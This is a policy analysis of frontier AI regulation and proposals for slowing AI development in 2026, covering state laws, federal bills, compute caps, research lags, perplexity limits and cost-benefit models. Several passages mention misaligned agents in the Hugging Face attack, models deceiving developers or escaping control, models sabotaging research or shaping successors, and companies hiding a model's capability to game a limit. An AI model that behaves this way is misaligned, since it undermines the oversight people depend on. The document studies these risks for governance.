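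### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory that trains very large models but earns less than that can avoid them.

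Its definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage suggest. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
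- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A hundred separate frauds that cost $20 million each would not count, although together they would cost $2 billion.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, their safeguards, and how they review those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must follow that framework and explain any significant change within 30 days. They also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

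Nobody can use SB 53 to block a release just because the model is too dangerous. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a company that published a reckless framework and followed it could comply with the law. The penalty is also much smaller than the EU's maximum fine, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

New York came close to adopting a stopping rule. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with rules modelled on California's. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's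 definition of catastrophic risk. It is stricter than California's law on reporting, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office to oversee developers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends starting with disclosure because rules written too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and allows public bodies to check their claims. A year after the law passed, the report still treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about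 serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement.

The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026, may have fallen outside SB 53's rule for reporting critical incidents. Under SB 53, an incident is critical if someone gains access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if loss of control kills or injures someone. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the deception clause could plausibly have applied, and even that is debatable.

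The new laws seem to have led companies to cover more dangers. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 includes cyberattacks, which the company's own policy leaves out, and sorts models' capabilities into tiers. OpenAI's legal compliance document has tiers for harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code names but the company's Preparedness Framework omits. Companies would find it harder to drop a danger that the law names than to change a voluntary policy.

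More governments are adopting or proposing the same duties for AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four measures that recur in US state bills and international rules, including requirements to write a safety framework, publish it and assess risks. These measures make a developer's decisions visible but don't give a government the power to reverse them.

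### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which results would cause concern or what would follow from them.

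On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

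| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
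| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes any problems |

The layers cover training as well as deployment, which is an improvement on rules that begin at release. But as Mascellino describes them, they include no levels of danger and no condition under which a company must stop. An auditor could therefore find that every control worked as designed, even if the model should never have been built.

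The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for future laws, but for now a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

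### Should a government be able to block a model?

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills had shown the need for binding rules. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States. Outside evaluators would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

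Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published at the same time, gives the details. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would bring in large laboratories that have no products to sell. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the company's best models would review the full version.

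Under one option in the framework, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

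Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power, which could include requiring the agency to go to court or to rely on the violations listed instead of its own view of the risk. The second restriction would protect a company from an official with a grudge. It would also stop the agency from acting on secret intelligence that the evaluator hadn't seen.

Anthropic's plan resembles aviation regulation only loosely. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator certifies it, but under Anthropic's plan a company could release a model unless the agency found a reason to intervene. Models whose safety was uncertain would therefore usually be released.

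OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would involve the government earlier but give it less power. The proposal appeared on 2 June, the day after an executive order on frontier AI (Khan, 2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". Developers would decide whether to deploy, and would publish the findings and their response.

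If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would stop a slow centre from holding up the industry, but it would also let Congress weaken the check by underfunding the centre. OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents would cover only deployed models, so it would have excluded the unreleased prototype that helped attack Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI urges caution, arguing that the centre first needs money, expertise and credibility. This justifies phasing in a power to block releases, but OpenAI does not propose such a power, even at a later stage. That fits poorly with its view that governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the safeguards.

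### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It was narrower than the company's June framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

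Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

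Critics of Anthropic's draft preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act would set standards and a licensing system for them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act would also create a public register of large developers, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the evaluators remain independent.

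Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would give the Commerce Department no authority to set safety standards later. Since the new federal power would be so hard to use, Hashim argues that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June, that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

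Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research, and attributes its limits on government to the administration's recent treatment of Anthropic. Export controls had forced the company to take two models off the market for several weeks, so its fear of arbitrary power was well founded. That fear is a reason to require evidence and a quick appeal, but not to let evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

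### Levels set by government

The proposals so far would still let companies define most of the levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have the government define them. The national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set a common hazard scale and the safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan to implement it.

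Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and check during development whether the safeguards matched the hazard level. The proposal limits their role to national security, so they would not oversee business decisions or content moderation.

A common scale would apply the same levels to every company and make it harder for a company to move a threshold as its model approached it. But six months is very little time, and the agencies would face the same gaps in testing that left Anthropic unsure about its thresholds. They could meet the deadline by setting provisional levels, provided they revised them often.

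The proposal is vague about what happens when a model lacks the safeguards for its level. It promises "real consequences", but the penalties it describes are for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. Those penalties also appear in a part about military and intelligence uses. The proposal does not expressly give anyone the power to block a release, so an examiner who found a serious problem could tell the company to fix it but would have no clear way to enforce the instruction.

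Governments outside the United States are considering similar steps. China's National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on how to grade AI safety risks, and warns that AI's self-improvement could outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. It is guidance from a standards body, not a law. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the absence of risk thresholds, definitions of acceptable harm, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee, made up of members of Parliament, wants the government to fill these gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the world's leading testers of frontier models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and it cannot act if it disagrees with them about a model's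 safety.

### At what level, and on whose finding?

The laws and proposals differ most clearly in when they would let a government refuse a frontier model:

| Law or proposal | Level at which government may say no | Whose finding counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No number: when the Commission considers restriction or withdrawal necessary and appropriate | The Commission |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | None | Nobody |
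| White House accord | None | Nobody |
| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | None | Nobody, although the federal centre evaluates the model |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or missing or inadequate assessments | The developer or an independent evaluator on the risk, and the agency on the other violations |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal court, after a petition by the Commerce Department |
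| Common hazard scale, November 2026 | Not specified | Government agencies set the levels and examiners check the safeguards |

The draft bill is the only one with numbers, but the word "imminent" limits the power more than the numbers do. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 to 3 percent. That adds 20 expected deaths a year, and over five years it raises the chance of at least one attack from about 5 to 14 percent. Yet nobody could show on any given day that an attack was imminent, so a court could accept the whole estimate and still refuse to block the model. A limit on added risk per year would fit such dangers better.

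Choosing who decides involves a trade-off, which another invented example can illustrate. Suppose one in every 100 new models is dangerous. An agency objects to 80 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, to 5 percent of harmless ones. A court then upholds 80 percent of the justified objections and 5 percent of the mistaken ones.

| Who has to agree | Dangerous models released, per 100 models | Harmless models blocked, per 100 models |
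|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 0.20 | 4.95 |
| Agency and court | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Requiring the court's agreement prevents 4.7 mistaken blocks per 100 models but allows 0.16 additional dangerous releases, which is about 29 mistaken blocks prevented for each additional dangerous release. The requirement is therefore worthwhile unless a dangerous release is more than about 29 times as bad as a mistaken block. If a mistaken block costs $100 million, that threshold is $2.9 billion. A bad cyberattack might cost less than that, but a pandemic would cost many times more.

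A temporary order would ease this trade-off. The agency could block a model at once, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A mistaken block would last weeks instead of indefinitely, and a dangerous model would stay off the market while the judges considered the evidence. Anthropic's June framework lists this option for imminent risks. It would be just as useful for a slower danger like the one above, because people who download a model during a long court case may keep it even if the court rules against it.

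## How could AI development be slowed without being stopped?

The companies' frameworks contain almost no rules for pacing development. In the second half of 2026, employees, executives and outside researchers proposed several. Different proposals would limit a developer's computing power, its use of new models in research, the risk it creates, or how well its models predict text.

### The letter and the essay

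In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more employees signed afterwards. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not yet call for a slowdown.

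On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before supports this, though its margin of error is wide. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents that were just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

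The essay's plan has three steps. Companies would first give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step does not slow development by itself, but it would let outsiders verify a promise to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

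Amodei did not support the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, and still thinks it made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

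This fits Carlsmith's point that restraint helps only if people use the time, but it covers only one way to use it. The July signatories said the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development. Lawyers and engineers could have worked on audits of computing power or on legal thresholds in 2023 without capable agents to study.

### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. It proposes five principles for legislation on frontier companies and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The details in this table come from summaries in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) and InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

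| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | A safety review of each important new algorithm before it goes into training |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block training as well as release | No general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
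| Embedded evaluators | Access like that of employees | The METR team, with more evaluators to follow |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve its successors | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

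Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, will move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

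The delay is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic accepted it without a crisis of its own. But the company decides when the delay ends. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he wants a law because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were cautious.

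### Keeping new models out of research

The speed limit targets the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the actual delay is shorter because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait. If the new model would make research twice as fast, 14 days with the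 old one achieve as much as seven with the new one, so each wait delays progress by only seven days, and all six delay it by 42. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law, the same calculation gives a delay of six to nine months.

A developer could also get around the rule by putting a nearly finished model to work before training officially ends, or by deciding that an upgrade is too small to count as an advance. Amodei defends the 14 days only as a first step. He says they stop a new model from immediately improving the next one and give people some time to study the new model, and that Anthropic may lengthen them.

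The AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait in August. Under one option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. If six models in a row each helped to build the next, the waits would add up to four and a half years. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to its own ends.

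Such a long lag would give companies a strong reason to cheat. An engineer might ask the newest model to tidy code that is part of a training program, and a company could describe a lot of its research as tidying code. Auditors would therefore have to distinguish AI research from the model's other uses. Lifland and colleagues accept that auditors will need this ability for their strictest option, a limit on risk, but enforcing the lag would require it just as much. They think the government could require some form of pacing almost immediately, but that preparation would make it work better and cost less.

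### Limits on computing power

Auditors can count chips more easily than they can judge what an engineer is doing. As an alternative to the lag, Lifland and colleagues would require each company to use at least, say, 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including all research that makes models more capable.

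A company could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would make the company publish all code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions, rather than ask auditors to tell the two apart. Rivals would then get any capability advance made there, and outsiders could spot flagrant violations. This is a clever incentive, but a company that broke the rule would also be handing the advance to less careful developers. The government would also measure how capable the best models were, preferably with some private tests that companies could not train for, and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast.

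In November, two members of the group published a simpler version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would cap capability research at 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027. In their example of a company today, capability research uses 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent, and all other research, including safety, 4 percent. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

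Cutting research's share of computing power from 64 to 15 percent leaves a company with less than a quarter of its former research computation. If its total computing power triples every year, its research computation will return to its old level after about 16 months, since 0.15 × 3^1.32 ≈ 0.64. The cap sets the company back once, and after that its research computation grows as quickly as before. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

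To show that it was keeping to the cap, a company would take three steps:

1. It logs every job on its chips in a database, with the type of work, the user and the hours used, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
2. AI systems and people classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities.
3. The company publishes the resulting shares, and an independent auditor verifies them.

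Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every form of pacing needs something like a log of all the computation a company uses, because the company could otherwise obey a rule on some of its chips and ignore it on the rest. The log also has to include an estimate of how much computing capacity sits idle, so that an auditor who knows how many chips there are can look for missing hours. Chips the auditor doesn't know about would be harder to detect.

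Classifying jobs leaves more room for argument. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they list separately any customer conversations that the company uses for training. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from work that isn't counted as capability research. That condition is hard to meet when a small experiment can reveal a better algorithm.

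### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues regard computing shares and lags as imperfect proxies for danger. Once the institutions exist, they would prefer to cap risk directly. A company might, for example, have to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month, as judged by several independent assessors. By the formula given earlier, this limit would allow each company to create a risk of about 11 percent a year, so it is not very strict.

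A risk ceiling is attractive because it would give companies a reason to look for safer methods. Under a computing cap, a company gains nothing by choosing a training method that is ten times less efficient but much easier to monitor. Under a risk ceiling, choosing that method would lower the company's assessed risk, and a company with a strong safety case could move ahead. Companies would also benefit from agreeing to use the safer method together.

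The weakness of a risk ceiling is that nobody can confirm an estimate of 1 percent. A company could look for lenient assessors, withhold unfavourable evidence, or argue endlessly over assumptions. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, and that this makes the rule more vulnerable than the others to a malicious or incompetent government. They would therefore introduce it last, after simpler limits have allowed time to prepare. That is sensible, because a ceiling introduced now would depend on the same kind of estimates that left Anthropic unable to say whether its models had crossed a threshold.

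### Limits on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no estimate of danger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the token that actually came at each position i a probability of pᵢ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

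Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, the same as for a random choice between two equally likely tokens.

InfoQ reports that OpenAI's internal figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be, and he expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross before reaching a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitoring of models' written reasoning.

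Such a limit would catch progress from more efficient algorithms, which computing caps miss because these algorithms lower a model's perplexity without requiring more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

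Differences in how companies split text into tokens make their results harder to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to −100 for both. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports 1.0, and one that divides it into 125 reports 0.8. The second would seem much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular difference.

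A company could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that trains an extremely capable model never to use the letter Z. The model gives any Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could instead choose unusual training data or a different training objective, and it might be unclear whether this was cheating.

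Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any prediction skill the company had hidden. They expect people to catch the worst abuses and improve the standard over time. They are more concerned that a model can gain abilities after pretraining, a gap that Pachocki also acknowledges. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal as a first standard, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, though Pachocki did not name an enforcer.

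A week later, OpenAI took up the idea at a higher level in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoQ's summary, the ceiling would rise as safety and security improved, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control in practice if it were far beyond human understanding, so better alignment alone would not remove this reason for a ceiling.

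### When a limit ends

Nearly all these mechanisms build up an overhang, progress that a company could make quickly once the limit ends. A perplexity limit lets better algorithms accumulate unused, and someone could leak or steal them. A company under a computing cap can move its chips back to capability research, and a company under a lag already has stronger models in reserve. In 2023, critics made the same objection to a pause.

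In a hypothetical case, developers without a limit would go from today's models to a dangerous level in 12 months. If a limit held them at today's level for a year and they then caught up in three months, they would reach the dangerous level after 15 months, only three months later than without the limit. People would have a full year to study today's models, but only three months instead of 12 to study the models in between.

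Whether that trade is good depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models. If Amodei is right that these models are an almost endless source of insight, the quiet year is worth a lot. If the worst problems appear only in stronger models, it may be worth less than the nine months of gradual progress people would lose. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and that governments could avoid most of the rush by lifting the limit in stages or keeping it in place. They would also restrict work on better pretraining algorithms, so less unused progress builds up.

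### Deciding on the thresholds first

The Institute for Progress proposed a more conditional approach in August. The government would define thresholds for automated AI research now and slow development only if a company crossed one. Like other if-then commitments, the proposal should appeal to people who think the danger is low, and it gives officials time to write the rules before an emergency.

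A company would have an incentive to find that it had not crossed the threshold, because it could then avoid the limit. Anthropic described the same incentive when it dropped its promise to pause. The institute also recommends placing federal testers inside AI companies, which would make the limit harder to avoid.

A legal trigger for slowing development is also hard to time. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. A law that set its trigger at doubled progress might have to slow companies on the day it took effect, while a higher trigger would let self-improvement go further before anyone acted. Defining the thresholds now is useful whichever trigger is chosen, but it does not settle whether to wait. Anyone who accepts Amodei's first reason should think the wait is nearly over.

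### Should AI executives set the pace?

Many people distrust the companies making these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can lead to a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The November announcements did not alarm its new shareholders, and Parekh reported that the stock was up about 8 percent in early trading that day.

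In remarks quoted by InfoQ, Trump's adviser David Sacks objected that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, although the strongest models now take about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1 percent of the frontier could burden small companies with rules that only large ones can afford. A start-up that adapted someone else's open model might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei says that Anthropic supports rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. The framework that Anthropic published in June would have spared most start-ups, because it applied only to companies that also had high revenue or research spending. Sacks is right about the sample legislation if it has no such test.

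Not all pacing rules favour the leader, however. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier applies only to the companies at the front and gives the others time to catch up. The costs that Sacks described come mostly from audits and paperwork. Legislators could raise the computing threshold and keep the waiting period.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will draw other companies into a "race to the top" on safety, and admits that this works best if Anthropic leads. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore also speeding up the race to superintelligence, with safety standards that remain far too low. But Mowshowitz strongly supports Amodei's positions that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal bill, and that companies that obey the bill should still be liable for harm they cause through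 carelessness. Amodei's position on states is hard to reconcile with the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated a few weeks earlier, which would have overridden state laws.

These objections are reasons for legislatures to write the limits and for someone other than the companies to check compliance, but none of them shows that slowing down is a mistake. Amodei also says he wants legislated limits and outside checks.

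### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to slow down together before a law exists face a legal risk, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treated public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

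Both positions are right, but about different mechanisms. Anthropic chose its 14-day wait and six-week delay on its own. Published computing shares would also let a company show that it had slowed down and leave the others to respond. Pachocki's common limits are more exposed, because they work only if competitors agree not to build better products for a while. A public statement in favour of slowing down falls between these, since several companies can support the same policy without making an agreement.

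A waiver would protect useful talks, but it could also shield companies that wanted to slow down for profit. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may share and leave the limits themselves to the government. If a law set the waiting period or the computing cap, each company could comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

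## How long a delay is worth its cost?

The pacing proposals include waits of 14 days, six weeks or nine months, mostly with no derivation. The earlier break-even example took the benefit of a delay as given. Several economists and philosophers have built models that calculate it from how fast safety research lowers the risk and what people lose while they wait. Each model below covers a single developer or society and leaves out how rivals would respond.

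### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an AI that speeds up growth but might end humanity. The model uses these quantities:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption while the AI runs.
- δ is the yearly chance that the AI causes extinction.
- c is consumption per person, u(c) is the well-being it brings in a year, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more unit of it.
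- v(c) is what one more year of life is worth to people, counted in years of consumption. It equals u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Another year of the AI brings growth worth g and a risk that costs δ × v(c). Society should therefore keep it running as long as

δ × v(c) < g.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. If the AI produces growth of 10 percent a year, society should run it only if the risk is below 0.10 / 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. At a risk of 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on. At 1 percent, it should run the AI until v, which rises as people get richer and value their lives more, reaches 10.

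How long society runs the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and society stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

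Longer lives change the answer again. In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year if it succeeds. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | AI does not affect lifespans | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

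Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent. A lower death rate matters much more because it adds years of life, which extinction takes away.

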